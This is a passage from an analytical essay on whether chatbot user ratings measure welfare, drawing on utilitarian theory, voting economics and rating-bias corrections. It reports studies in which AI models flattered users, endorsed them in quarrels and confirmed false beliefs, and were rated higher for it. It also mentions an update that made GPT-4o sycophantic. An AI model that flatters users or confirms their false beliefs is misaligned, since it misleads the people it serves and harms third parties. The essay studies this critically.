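People who never use the chatbot have no exchanges, so nᵢ is zero and they add nothing to R, however much the new version helps or harms them.

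R also gives frequent users extra weight, which is sometimes right. If the new version saves programmers one minute per exchange, a programmer who uses it 300 times a month saves five hours, and a utilitarian should count that gain as 300 times the gain of someone who uses it once. The extra weight is a mistake when people's stakes don't grow with use. Someone who asks once whether two medicines are safe together may have more at stake than someone who chats about films 300 times.

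Each rating also counts the same, however much the response affected the user. One user presses thumbs-up because a joke was funny, and another because the chatbot talked them out of taking a dangerous dose of painkillers. R rises by one in each case. It would match W only if people with more at stake rated proportionally more often, or if the errors happened to cancel out.

Even that would not be enough if people approved of things that harmed them. R tracks W only if people rate the new version positively when it makes them better off and negatively when it makes them worse off. Ron's thumbs-up for drug B has the wrong sign, and if many people in his position rated the answer, R would favour the more harmful version more strongly.

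For some decisions, total ratings probably track total welfare well enough. Suppose a new version of an AI system stops cutting off long answers in mid-sentence. Most people who notice will benefit a little and know it at once, and hardly anyone outside the conversation will be worse off. If the developer gives the old and new versions to randomly chosen groups and the new one gets more thumbs-up, a utilitarian has good reason to prefer it. Ratings are a less reliable guide when a change's effects are uneven, delayed or felt by someone other than the user.

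### A warmer tone

Imagine that a developer gives its chatbot a warmer tone, which also makes it readier to take the user's side in a quarrel. A thousand people use the new version once each. For 600 of them the conversation is slightly more pleasant, a gain of 1 each, and 300 are neither better nor worse off. The other 100 come away so sure of themselves that they damage a friendship, and they lose 10 each. The change also costs 50 people who do not use the chatbot, the friends on the other side of some of these quarrels, 4 each. The total change in welfare is:

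W = (600 × 1) + (300 × 0) − (100 × 10) − (50 × 4) = −600

The new tone therefore does more harm than good. But 40 of the 100 harmed users like it, because it was kind to them and they do not connect it with what happened to the friendship. The other 60 dislike it. If 5% of those who like the tone and 5% of those who dislike it rate it, the developer receives 30 thumbs-up from users who gained, 2 thumbs-up from harmed users who liked the tone, and 3 thumbs-down. With 32 up and 3 down, R is +29 and 91% of the ratings are favourable.

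The developer might suspect that too few people had given ratings, and try to get more people to rate. The table shows what the developer would find if the 300 indifferent users still gave no rating.

| Who rates | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Share favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of users with an opinion | 32 | 3 | 91% |
| All users with an opinion | 640 | 60 | 91% |
| The same users and the 50 non-users | 640 | 110 | 85% |
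| The same people, all aware of how the tone affected them | 600 | 150 | 80% |

Even if everyone affected took part and understood the consequences, four-fifths of the ratings would favour the change, because far more people gain from the tone than lose by it. The total effect on welfare is negative only because those who lose by it lose much more per person than the others gain. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't record the size of these gains and losses.

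The developer also could not work out the damage from its ratings. If the 100 harmed users had lost 1 each instead of 10, W would have been +300, and the developer could still have received the same 32 thumbs-up and 3 thumbs-down. It would need other evidence to tell these cases apart, such as interviews with users some weeks later and with the people they had quarrelled with.

These numbers are invented, and a real change of tone might do far more good than harm. The formula also assumes that one person's pleasant conversation can be compared with another person's lost friendship. Such comparisons are rough, but a developer that relies on R also makes one by treating each rated conversation as equally important, which is a very bad comparison in this example.

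### When people approve of what may harm them

The example of the 40 users who like a tone that harms them is plausible. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, in *Science*) compared advice from 11 AI models, including GPT-4o, with people's responses. On average, the models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where strangers judge personal quarrels, all by writers the forum had found to be in the wrong. The models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

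Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the one closest to ordinary use, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Some got a sycophantic chatbot that endorsed what they had done, and the others got one that disapproved. Compared with the other group, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot afterwards rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, an increase of 25%, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or take other steps to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions.

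Everyone in the experiment was asked to rate the answers, so self-selection by raters cannot explain why the sycophantic chatbot scored better. A developer that persuaded every user to rate every answer might still reward flattery. In another of the experiments, participants who were told that their advice came from an AI trusted it less, but it swayed their judgement of the quarrel just as much.

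The other person in the quarrel also stood to lose something, but nobody asked for their opinion. The sycophantic answers were less likely to mention that person or consider their point of view. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproving answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones. User ratings don't capture this loss, because the person who misses out on an apology has no way to rate the advice that discouraged it.

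The study has limits that matter for a utilitarian. The researchers compared endorsement with disapproval because they found that people often read neutral answers as mild support. The results therefore do not show how much worse flattery is than a balanced reply. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. This is less of a problem in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in quarrels that the Reddit forum had already judged against them. Sycophantic answers had larger effects there, making participants 21% to 28% less willing to make amends. But all three experiments mainly measured what people intended to do, and none tracked whether their relationships suffered.

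Ratings of Claude show a similar pattern in ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for ones in which Claude might confirm a user's false beliefs, make moral judgements in the user's place, or take over personal decisions such as what to write to a partner. They called this risk "disempowerment potential" because they could see it in the transcripts but could seldom see actual harm. According to Anthropic's summary, the severe form was rare, occurring in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgements and 1 in 6,000 for personal decisions.

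The researchers applied the same classification to a separate sample of conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation, for all three risks and across topics. Users had often asked for the kind of response they received, with questions such as "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?"

The pattern changed when a conversation showed signs that the risk had led to actual harm. Approval fell well below average where users had adopted Claude's moral judgements, or had acted on its advice and regretted it, for example by sending a message Claude drafted and later saying "it wasn't me". But approval stayed above average where users seemed to have accepted false beliefs, even though some had then ended relationships or confronted people they suspected of plotting against them. Users marked Claude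 down for harm they had noticed, and people who hold a false belief do not usually know that it is false. Harsanyi's preference for real success over an illusion of it applies here, because these users presumably wanted to know whether someone was really plotting against them.

This evidence is weaker than evidence from an experiment. Each rating covered a whole conversation, so a user may have liked some other part of it, and the researchers could not see how the same person would have rated a more cautious answer. The raters were also self-selected. The classifier made mistakes, although more than 95% of its labels were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale.

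User ratings do not always determine a model's behaviour directly. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used Claude to produce 360 conversations that invited risky replies, generated up to 32 answers to each, and selected the one that the reward model scored highest. This selection barely changed the share of risky answers, so the reward model neither showed the strong preference for them that users' ratings suggested nor reduced them. A developer that gives raw ratings more weight takes a greater risk, as OpenAI found when an update made GPT-4o sycophantic.

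### Who decides what people truly prefer

If ratings can mislead, a developer might set them aside and try to serve users' informed preferences instead. One could object that this is paternalistic, because the developer would be overruling adults for their own good, claiming to know what they would want if they thought about it properly. Since nobody can observe an informed preference, the developer could attribute to users whatever preferences suited it.

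An example from Sharma and colleagues shows that the worry is serious. A user who has a report due at five o'clock and has not eaten by one in the afternoon tells the chatbot that they cannot think straight and asks it to "just decide for me". One answer tells the user to eat something immediately, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. Another gives much the same advice but leaves the decision to the user, reminding them that they know their own situation better. The reward model scored the direct answer higher, although the researchers' classifier had marked it as supporting disempowerment. Many people would agree with that ranking. The user wanted someone else to make a small decision on a bad day, and it is hard to see what further information would have changed their mind. The researchers acknowledge that high ratings for such answers could reflect a robust human desire to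 defer.

Harsanyi's theory offers some protection against this kind of overreach, because an informed preference has to be the person's own. He considers a drug addict who might be better off giving up the drug. He argues that we can learn what is in the addict's interest only by finding out what the addict concludes after careful thought, and a request for medical help would be good evidence of that. He also mentions Sigmund Freud, who refused strong painkillers during his last illness because he preferred to think clearly in torment. A doctor who assumed that any well-informed patient would choose relief would have been wrong about Freud.

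This suggests that a developer should give people better information and ask them again, instead of guessing what they would say. A week after users asked for help with a difficult message, it could ask whether they had sent it and would want the same kind of help next time. Some who first pressed thumbs-up would probably change their answer. If most still preferred the chatbot to write the whole message, the developer would have little ground for insisting that they truly wanted something else.

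Asking again would not help a user who still believed in a plot that did not exist. Someone would have to decide that the belief was false, and the case for overruling the rating depends on how well they could show that. Ron's case is easy, since he and his doctor both want him to recover and disagree only about which drug will work. Deciding whether a user's partner is manipulative is much harder when the chatbot has heard only one side. And if a user knows all the facts but values bluntness or comfort more than the developer thinks wise, then under Harsanyi's theory the user has made no mistake for the developer to correct.

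The objection from paternalism also covers only part of the problem. A developer that protects the former partner from a user is not overruling the user for the user's own good, any more than a law against burglary is meant to benefit burglars. In the example of the warmer tone, the developer could take the 40 harmed users who like it entirely at their word and count each of them as gaining 1. The total would then be:

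W = 600 + 40 − (60 × 10) − (50 × 4) = −160

The tone would still do more harm than good, and the developer could reject it without claiming to know anyone's mind better than they did. But if the developer also ignored the 50 non-users, the total would be +40 and it would keep the tone. A developer reluctant to second-guess its users therefore has more reason to find out how the tone affects everyone else.

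### Who does the counting

Suppose the developer has measured everyone's gains and losses correctly and drops the warmer tone. A user who misses it could still ask why the company gets to decide, as with the executive who chose the best rule on addresses. Sen and Williams (1982) explain in *Utilitarianism and beyond* that utilitarianism, as a guide to public policy, assumes that some supreme body chooses for society as a whole. Adding up gains and losses doesn't settle the prior question of whether such a body should exist, and a society can instead divide decisions among many people and institutions.

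Some utilitarians reply that their theory can itself recommend dividing power in this way, if that makes people better off. The case for doing so is good here. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery made people more willing to return, so a company that profits from their return has a reason to underestimate the harm flattery does, perhaps without its staff realising. A utilitarian could therefore want outsiders to check the company's estimates, or want users to set the tone for themselves where it affects nobody else. But these arrangements would be justified only by their results. If a company could estimate everyone's welfare better than any outside body, this argument would favour leaving the decision to the company, and there would be no further answer for a user who asked what gave the company the right to decide.

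Counting everybody also gives weight to some preferences that perhaps should have none. Sen and Williams imagine Mr A, who does not want to read a certain book but wants even more for Ms B not to read it. Many people might similarly dislike a chatbot discussing contraception with strangers. If the developer counted those preferences in full, a large disapproving public could outweigh the smaller number of people who need the information. Ratings have an advantage in this respect because users can rate only their own conversations. A utilitarian can try to get the same protection by refusing to count preferences about other people's private lives, but then needs some principle besides preference satisfaction to decide which preferences to exclude.

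Counting everyone's welfare equally also does not guarantee the former partner's safety. Suppose 1,000 users would each gain 1 unit of welfare from a chatbot that finds people's addresses, and one former partner would lose 500. The total is +500, which favours giving out the address even though the developer has counted the former partner's loss in full. *Utilitarianism, Rights and Equality* (2009) notes that people usually read Bentham's maxim as a reminder to include everyone's interests in the calculation, not as a declaration of rights that protect anyone from the result. Sen and Williams complain that utilitarianism treats people as places where welfare is found, much as a study of national petrol consumption treats individual petrol tanks.

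A utilitarian can answer that this calculation leaves out the effect on everyone else. If 10,000 other people each lose 0.1 because they now know that any stranger can find them, the total falls by 1,000, to −500, and the developer should refuse. Mill thought that rules against hurting people should normally take priority over other aims because they protect such vital interests. The utilitarian's answer is probably correct for addresses, since almost everyone has an interest in not being found by someone dangerous. But it makes the former partner's safety depend on how many other people would be afraid. If only 1,000 people learned what the chatbot could do, together they would lose 100, the total would be +400, and the developer would have reason to hand over the address and keep it secret that it had done so.

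## Whether choosing to rate shows how much people care

Total ratings could still track total welfare if people with more at stake rated proportionally more often. A utilitarian can defend ratings by arguing that they do, because rating takes a little effort and only people who care enough will make it. If that is right, a developer that got every user to rate would make its data worse, because someone with almost nothing at stake would count as much as someone with a great deal at stake.

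The argument borrows from economists' models of elections in which voting takes time or trouble and people may stay home.

### How effort can reveal a stake

Chakravarty, Kaplan and Myles (2010), in *The Benefits of Costly Voting*, argue that making voting burdensome can improve the result by keeping people with weak preferences away, even if the burden itself benefits no one.

In a two-person example adapted from theirs, one voter wants A and the other wants B. Each is equally likely to have a stake of 1 or 7, meaning how much better off that person is if their side wins, and a coin toss breaks ties. If voting has no downside, both vote and the coin always decides. Now suppose voting itself makes a person 0.6 worse off. Whatever the other person does, a vote raises the voter's chance of winning by a half. That is worth 0.5 to someone with a stake of 1, who doesn't vote, and 3.5 to someone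 with a stake of 7, who does. When the stakes differ, which happens half the time, the person with more at stake now always wins. This raises the pair's expected welfare by 3 in those cases, or 1.5 on average. Voting reduces their combined welfare by 0.6 on average, so the net gain is 0.9.

In a large election, the same reasoning says that a person votes if:

cost of voting < chance of deciding the outcome × stake

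Suppose the burden of voting varies from person to person and is spread evenly from zero upwards. Someone with twice as much at stake is then twice as likely to find voting worth the trouble. Each side's votes are therefore proportional to the total its members have at stake, which is what a utilitarian wants to compare.

For example, side A has 900 members with a stake of 1 each, and side B has 100 members with a stake of 12 each. B has more at stake in total, 1,200 against 900. The table shows the result if everyone votes and the result if turnout is 1% per unit of stake, so that 1% of A and 12% of B vote.

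| Who votes | Votes for A | Votes for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 900 | 100 | A |
| 1% for each unit of stake | 9 | 12 | B |
| The same, but voting costs B's members twice as much | 9 | 6 | A |

The side with less at stake wins if everyone votes, but voluntary voting corrects this as long as voting is equally burdensome for both sides. The figures are averages, and with so few voters, luck would often change the result. B would win only about 70% of the time in the second case, but would almost certainly win in a much larger electorate.

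*Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* (Krishna and Morgan, 2015) proves that, under certain conditions, a large election by majority rule chooses the option with the greater total welfare with probability one. The option favored by only 10% of people can then win if they care more than nine times as much as the other 90%. The paper also shows that the election can choose the option with less total welfare if the conditions fail.

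Krishna and Morgan's 2012 draft shows why the argument still holds despite a complication the table omits. A vote for the side that is behind is more likely to be decisive, because that side is more likely to be one vote short than one vote ahead. This raises that side's turnout and narrows the gap, but cannot reverse it. If the side with more at stake in total expected fewer votes, its members would also have the better chance of deciding the outcome. They would then cast more votes, which is a contradiction. The argument also doesn't require voting costs to be spread evenly. In a large electorate the chance of deciding the outcome is tiny, so only people with costs close to zero vote, and over such a narrow range almost any smooth spread of costs is roughly even.

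According to the draft, only simple majority rule has this property. If a change needs two-thirds of the votes, the election in effect counts opponents' welfare four times as heavily as everyone else's. The higher threshold favours opponents directly, and it also makes each of their votes more likely to be decisive, so more of them vote. A developer that required two-thirds of raters to favour a new rule would therefore lose the utilitarian result, even if its raters behaved as the theory assumes.

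The theory assumes that each person has one vote on a choice between two known options, knows their own stake, and votes only to affect the result. It also assumes that the burden of voting is unrelated to which side people are on or how much they care, and that total welfare includes only people entitled to vote.

### Saving effort by letting people stay home

Another argument for voluntary voting applies even if everyone cares equally. *Costly Voting* (Börgers, 2004) assumes that they do, but that people differ in which option they prefer and in how much trouble it is to vote. As Chakravarty and colleagues summarise the result, voluntary voting is better than both compulsory voting and choosing the winner at random. Compulsory voting uses everyone's preferences but puts everyone to the trouble of voting, and a random choice avoids that trouble by ignoring preferences. Each person who votes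 also harms others by making their votes less likely to be decisive, which Ghosal and Lockwood describe as the reason too many people can vote in Börgers's model.

This is a weak defence of ratings. A click takes about a second, so letting people skip it saves them very little time. And a model in which everyone cares equally cannot show that people who choose to rate care more than those who don't.

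Börgers's result also depends on opinion being evenly split. Krasa and Polborn (2009), in *Is mandatory voting better than voluntary voting?*, let one side be larger and find that raising turnout usually improves welfare when the electorate is large. Members of the larger side tend to leave the voting to one another, so too few of them vote. In this model voting is at least a minimum burden for everyone, so people vote only if they have a high enough chance of being decisive. The result must therefore stay close even if opinion is lopsided, and the smaller side wins too often. Krishna and Morgan avoid this problem by assuming that voting is almost no burden for some people. That may be true of clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down, at least for users who do not mind a company reading their conversation.

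### Why people click when one click changes almost nothing

In *On the Representativeness of Voter Turnout*, Kaplow and Kominers (2020) doubt that people vote in large elections because they want to decide the outcome. They cite estimates that one vote had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 US presidential election, and about a 1 in 15,000 chance in a typical state legislative race. Many people vote anyway, so most of them must have other reasons, such as duty or enjoyment.

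Suppose that rating a response takes a cent's worth of effort and has a one in ten million chance of changing a rule. The rating would be worth the effort only to someone who valued the change at $100,000 or more. The same is true if training never ends and each rating moves the model slightly, instead of having a small chance of moving it a lot, because a ten-millionth of a change is worth no more to the user than a one in ten million chance of the whole change.

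People who rate for their own benefit must therefore get something from the act itself. They may want to vent, or to thank a chatbot they found kind. Kaplow and Kominers work out what happens when people vote only if the benefit they get from the act outweighs the effort. If neither the benefit nor the effort is related to people's opinions, those who vote are representative and the result is the same as with full turnout. In the example, if 10% of each side voted because they enjoyed it, A would win 90 to 10 even though B has more at stake. If the benefit or the effort varies with people's opinions, almost any result is possible.

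This does not quite defeat the defence, because people who care more may also get more satisfaction from expressing their views. Kaplow and Kominers accept that something like the utilitarian result can still hold if people with stronger preferences get more satisfaction from voting, although other plausible assumptions give quite different results. The defence then depends on whether people's urge to rate grows in proportion to their stake in the outcome.

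The evidence on raters gives little reason to expect that choosing to rate shows how much people care. Users were more likely to rate bad BlenderBot messages than good ones, which fits the idea that strong reactions lead to ratings. But Meta's users often sent a heart as they said goodbye, when very little was at stake. People seem to rate because of how an answer makes them feel, which need not match how much is at stake.

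A user might also rate for other people's sake. If a change would benefit ten million people by a dollar each, a one in ten million chance of bringing it about has an expected benefit of one dollar, which could easily justify a click. Some raters may think this way, since people who sent OpenAI written comments most often wanted to contribute to AI development. Ratings made for this reason depend on how generous the raters are and what they think would benefit others, so a developer cannot tell from them how much the raters themselves stand to gain or lose.

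Economists disagree about how much voters respond to their chance of deciding the outcome. Krasa and Polborn cite studies in which turnout rises when a race is close and supporters of the smaller side vote at higher rates, as the theory predicts. Kaplow and Kominers reply that close races also attract more publicity and campaigning, and cite field experiments in which people's beliefs about how close a race was had essentially no effect on turnout. *Free riders and Underdogs* finds some support for the theory in votes by shareholders of American companies between 2003 and 2011. Occasional voters turned out more when they disagreed with the majority of regular voters. This raised recorded support for the minority by 21% compared with support among all shareholders, but had only a 3.7% chance of reversing the result. Users know less than these voters about whether their ratings could change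 the outcome, because they cannot see how other people rate the same kind of answer.

Expressive motives do help the case against compulsion. *Is Compulsory Voting More Democratic?* argues that forcing uninterested people to vote adds random votes and makes the less popular candidate more likely to win. Suppose 100 users with a real opinion about a change split 55 to 45, and the developer makes another 900 users rate it, but they press a button at random. The side with 45 supporters will win more than a third of the time. Leaving the 900 alone would give a better result, but only because they have no opinion. It would not distinguish users who care a little from those who care a lot.

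### Unequal costs and mistaken stakes

Even if people with more at stake did feel a stronger urge to rate, differences in the effort required could undo the benefit. In the worked election, B loses once voting takes its members over a third more effort than it takes A's. Krasa and Polborn describe Colin Campbell's earlier finding that in a large election, the side whose members can vote with less effort almost certainly wins, whichever side the majority prefers.

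Clicking takes all users about the same time, but the loss of privacy varies and is often greatest where the most is at stake. If B's members had twelve times as much at stake but also gave up twelve times as much by voting, 1% of each side would vote and A would win 9 to 1, the same majority as in a compulsory vote.

Frequent users can give more ratings, which may also reverse the result. If each member of A has five times as many chances to rate as each member of B, A's 9 votes become 45 and B still has 12.

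In the formula, a person's stake is the difference between living under one rule and living under another. A user who presses thumbs-down when a chatbot refuses to find a former partner has not compared two rules, so the strength of their reaction may be a poor guide to how much they care about the policy, or even to whether they support it.

People also have to know what they stand to lose. If half of B's members don't realise the change affects them, B's votes fall from 12 to 6 and A wins. If all of B's members mistakenly believed that the change would help them, A would get 21 votes and B none, and the more they had at stake, the larger the majority against their interests would be. Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that people can make this mistake about flattery.

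This reasoning does not extend to people who cannot rate. Suppose 50 people who do not use the chatbot would each lose 10 if B won. The true totals would then be 1,400 for A and 1,200 for B, but B would still win the vote by 12 to 9.

A developer could test whether choosing to rate shows how much its users care. It could pick users at random, ask them weeks later how much a particular answer had affected them, and check whether they had rated it at the time. If the share who had rated rose steadily with the reported effect, and at the same rate in different groups of users, the ratings would contain information about how much users cared. Otherwise, the developer would still have a random sample of users who had said how much the answer mattered to them.

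### Asking people how much they care

People who are asked how much they care can exaggerate without losing anything. Quadratic voting tries to prevent this by giving each person a budget of tokens and charging n² tokens for n votes on the same issue. One vote costs 1 token, two cost 4 and twelve cost 144. Each extra vote costs 2 tokens more than the one before, so the second costs 3 and the twelfth costs 23. People who care more keep buying for longer, and because the price rises in equal steps, someone who cares twice as much buys about twice as many votes. If A's members each bought 1 vote and B's members each bought 12, B would win by 1,200 votes to 900, which matches the stakes exactly even though everyone votes.

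Tokens also reduce the problem that each person has only a tiny chance of deciding the outcome. Because tokens are worthless outside the ballot, a person deciding where to spend them weighs one remote chance against another, rather than against real effort. People still need some reason to vote at all.

The method works only if the ballot has several questions. If it had only one and everyone got 100 tokens, each person would spend them all on 10 votes, and A would win 9,000 to 1,000. With more questions, how people spend their tokens shows which questions matter most to each of them, but not whether one person has more at stake overall than another. Someone who fears a violent former partner would get the same number of tokens as someone with only mild preferences on every question.

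Charging real money would make it possible to compare how much people care, but a dollar means less to a rich person than to a poor one. Payments can also leave the group worse off. In *Why Voting?*, Drexl and Kleiner study how a committee should decide whether to accept a proposal, counting money paid to an outside agency as a loss. They find that when preferences meet certain regularity conditions, the committee does best to exclude payments and vote, with a fixed share of votes needed to pass the proposal. The money lost in payments would outweigh the benefit of measuring how strongly members care.

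In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues tried quadratic voting on a question about AI behaviour. They paid 114 American users of generative AI $30 each to consider GPT-4's description of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate. Participants discussed the description with an AI and with one another on a platform called Inclusive.AI, then voted on how to improve such descriptions. The options were to keep the current model, provide more specific facts, add a way for users to give feedback, or analyse the speakers' emotions.

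The researchers randomly assigned participants to quadratic voting or to weighted voting, in which votes rise in direct proportion to tokens. For each method, they divided tokens equally among the members of one group and gave 80% of the tokens in the other group to 20% of its members. Each of these favoured members had 16 times as many tokens as the others, which under quadratic voting would be enough for four times as many votes on a single option.

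In all four groups, participants put the largest share of their tokens on the option for more specific facts, between 33% and 43% on average, and the four options ranked in the same order by average share. Quadratic voting and equal tokens each made people less worried about an unexpected outcome. General satisfaction with the process varied little, from 3.89 to 4.17 out of 5, and was highest in the group that combined quadratic voting with unequal tokens.

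These results mainly concern perceived legitimacy. The researchers did not check whether people's tokens matched what they stood to gain or lose, and all the options concerned the same subject. A participant who cared deeply about how AI describes politics could not put more tokens on it than someone who took part for the $30. Participants did know what they were choosing between and could back one option more strongly than another, which a user cannot do with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Some participants doubted that developers would carry out the result.

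## Speaking for people who do not rate

Raters help decide how a chatbot treats other people, and caring strongly about an answer does not entitle them to do that. Legislators also decide for others, but their constituents elected them and can vote them out. Nobody elected the raters, so using their ratings to settle a question for everyone else requires another source of authority.

### Authority by lot

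Coyne argues that nobody gains authority over others just by becoming an annotator. Consent, fairness and democratic representation can each confer authority, but none gives it to a lone annotator. In his view, a group of annotators can acquire authority if it is a random or representative sample of the general population and the designers, or their company, consent to its authority over them. Companies seldom give this consent explicitly, but they can express it through the role and instructions they give the annotators.

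Coyne draws the idea of random selection from philosophers who would choose political representatives by lot. One of them, Alexander Guerrero, argues in *Against Elections* (2014) that voters usually know too little about what their representatives do to hold them to account, which helps powerful interests capture whoever wins. He would give lawmaking to panels of citizens chosen by lot, each dealing with one area of policy after hearing from experts. Ratings are much easier to capture than these panels, because anyone with an account can submit ratings, while nobody can campaign for a place on a panel.

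People who are not selected in a lottery also have some reason to accept the result, because they had the same chance as everyone else and a large panel will include people in their position in roughly the right proportion. But when a user asks an AI system for a former partner's address, the former partner has no chance to rate the response.

Someone who dislikes a panel's decision can still object that they did not choose its members and cannot remove them. Coyne admits that people recoil from giving a randomly chosen individual much authority, but thinks they accept a representative group more easily. That is probably true, but it only describes people's intuitions. A better reply is that the public did not choose the company's staff either, and the staff are much less like the public than the panel is.

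Random selection without the company's consent would produce only an opinion survey, which the company could ignore. Coyne responds to the objection that annotators can never have authority over designers who pick the questions and decide how to count the answers. He points out that governments create independent agencies to supervise the government itself, and argues that a company can likewise set up a process and then not interfere. This comparison is weaker the easier it is to take the power back, and a company can often do that in a meeting, while a government may need a new law to overrule an agency.

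Ratings currently meet neither of Coyne's conditions, since raters are self-selected and companies decide how much the ratings count. A company could meet the consent condition by promising to follow the ratings, but that would bind the company, and everyone its chatbot affects, to the views of a self-selected group.

Coyne would put only some questions to a representative group. He thinks designers may choose a chatbot's tone, because they own the product and other people have no standing in the matter, but should seek binding public input on whether it takes a stance on political controversies. This distinction is less clear when the chatbot's tone affects other people. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery made people less willing to apologise to someone they had quarrelled with, and that other person seems to have some standing in the choice of tone.

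### Representatives nobody chose

People can become representatives without being elected or chosen by lottery. In *The Representative Claim* (2010), the political theorist Michael Saward treats representation as a claim to speak for a group, which the group may accept or reject. The singer Bono, for example, has said that he represents many people in Africa, although they never asked him to. Laura Montanaro argues in *The Democratic Legitimacy of Self-Appointed Representatives* (2012) that such representatives can be legitimate if the people they speak for can authorise them and hold them to account without an election.

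On this view, a charity could speak for people in hiding from a violent former partner without choosing its staff by lot. If it misrepresented them, some could say so publicly or support another group instead. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) likewise suggest that advocacy groups and other organisations with technical expertise could represent the wider public in decisions about AI. The charity's accountability to people in hiding may be weak in practice, since they have good reason to avoid publicity and the charity may pay more attention to its donors.

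Raters lack even this much accountability. Other users cannot disown them, because they don't know who the raters are or how they rated. Users also have no obvious place to discuss the ratings. *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment* (Zent, Khadar and colleagues, 2026) defines an online community as people who gather around a shared identity and set of norms, and notes that ChatGPT's users do not form one.

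Most raters also do not claim to speak for anyone else. A user who presses thumbs-down after a refusal is complaining about one answer, and the company turns many such complaints into a claim about what users want. Applying Saward's approach would therefore mean examining the company's claim. If the company published it ("our users want fewer refusals of this kind") before acting, users who disagreed could reject it. The ratings would then only start the discussion, and the company's authority would depend partly on how it dealt with those users' objections.

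### Whom a decision affects

A representative has to represent some particular group, which raises the question of who belongs to it. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin examines one answer, that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. This principle explains why users alone should not decide on address requests, which also affect other people.

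A serious difficulty with the principle is that whom a decision affects depends on what is decided. If the chatbot keeps refusing address requests, the rule mainly affects users who want an address, but if it starts answering them, the rule affects everyone whose address it can find. The company would have to know the outcome before it could decide who should help choose it. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, and he accepts that this would give practically everyone in the world a vote on practically everything.

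Preference utilitarians do not have this difficulty, because they can add up the gains and losses under each rule, and a person the rule does not affect adds zero to its total. In a vote, that person counts as much as anyone else, so an electorate wide enough to include every former partner would also include a great many people with almost nothing at stake, who could easily outvote the former partners.

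Bachmann and colleagues partly address this by counting all affected people as stakeholders, including the public at large, but they allow different groups' preferences to carry different weight at different stages of development. They want a democratic body, such as a deliberative council advised by experts, to set the weights. Someone would still have to decide whom to include on that council, though a company could reasonably settle this by drawing members from the whole population.

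Ovadya and colleagues think the case for handing a decision to a democratic process is stronger when the decision harms or benefits third parties, when they cannot easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the effort. A rule on address requests fits this description well, unlike a rule on how often to use bullet points.

### Reweighting the ratings

A company that wants to keep using voluntary ratings can try to correct them. If it knows which topics people discuss and how often they rate answers on each, it can take a weighted average:

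estimated satisfaction = sum over topics of (share of all conversations × share of ratings that are positive)

Suppose personal conversations make up 20% of use but receive 60% of the ratings, and 90% of those ratings are positive. Factual questions make up the other 80% of use and receive 40% of the ratings, 60% of them positive. Counting every rating equally gives 78% satisfaction, but weighting each topic by its share of use gives 66% (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60%).

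Weighting the ratings by topic corrects the estimate only if, within each topic, people who rate are as satisfied as people who don't. If annoyed users are more likely to rate on every topic, the company will still underestimate satisfaction.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested how much this matters. They took 5,000 prompts from a public dataset, each with four answers scored by GPT-4. They counted an answer as good if it scored at least 7 out of 10, which about 62% did. They used software to group the prompts into 18 topics and discarded almost half of the answers because their prompts fitted none of these. They then simulated users who rated honestly but were more likely to rate bad answers than good ones. The table shows how far each estimate was from the true share of good answers.

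| How much more readily simulated users rated bad answers | Error with no correction | Error with topic weights | Error with topic weights and assumed rating rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more readily | 2.5 points | 0.8 points | 12.5 points |
| Up to 3 times | 18.0 points | 13.0 points | 4.4 points |
| Up to 10 times | 36.3 points | 26.1 points | 7.7 points |
| Up to 30 times | 43.0 points | 32.8 points | 12.9 points |

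The method in the last column did best whenever users rated bad answers more readily than good ones. For each topic, a company knows how many ratings it received and how many were positive. It must estimate three things from these two numbers: the share of users who were satisfied, how often satisfied users rate, and how often dissatisfied users rate. Many combinations fit the same data. Morandi and Viswanathan narrowed them down by assuming, with wide margins for error, that satisfied users rate about 7% of the time and dissatisfied users about two and a half times as often. At the setting of up to 10 times, the four versions of their model without these assumptions missed by 22 to 33 points.

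According to the paper's abstract, the error was 4 to 13 points with the full correction and 25 to 43 points without any. The detailed results match the first range but not the second, because the uncorrected error was only 2.5 points when users were equally likely to rate good and bad answers. In that case, the correction made the estimate much worse because it adjusted for a bias that wasn't there. The corrected estimates were also imprecise. In 50 simulations at the "up to 10 times" setting, the margin around the estimate always included the true value but was typically about 40 points wide in total.

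A company therefore needs to know which way its own ratings are biased. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that it can set the assumptions by counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and supposing that half of all answers are good. They think their assumptions are loose enough to tolerate a poor guess, but a poor guess can also get the direction of the bias wrong. A total that is about 76% positive, as it is for Claude, could mean that satisfied users rate more readily or that dissatisfied ones do. The company would have to find out which is closer to the truth, and Morandi and Viswanathan recommend checking the estimate against a small set of answers whose quality people have judged separately.

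This study had no real users and used GPT-4's scores as the ground truth. It also estimated the quality of answers, not anyone's values. Even with a perfect correction of this kind, a company would learn only how many users liked the answers they received, not which rule on addresses they would choose or how much the rule mattered to them. The correction cannot include non-users, because a group that gives no ratings adds nothing to the total at any weight.

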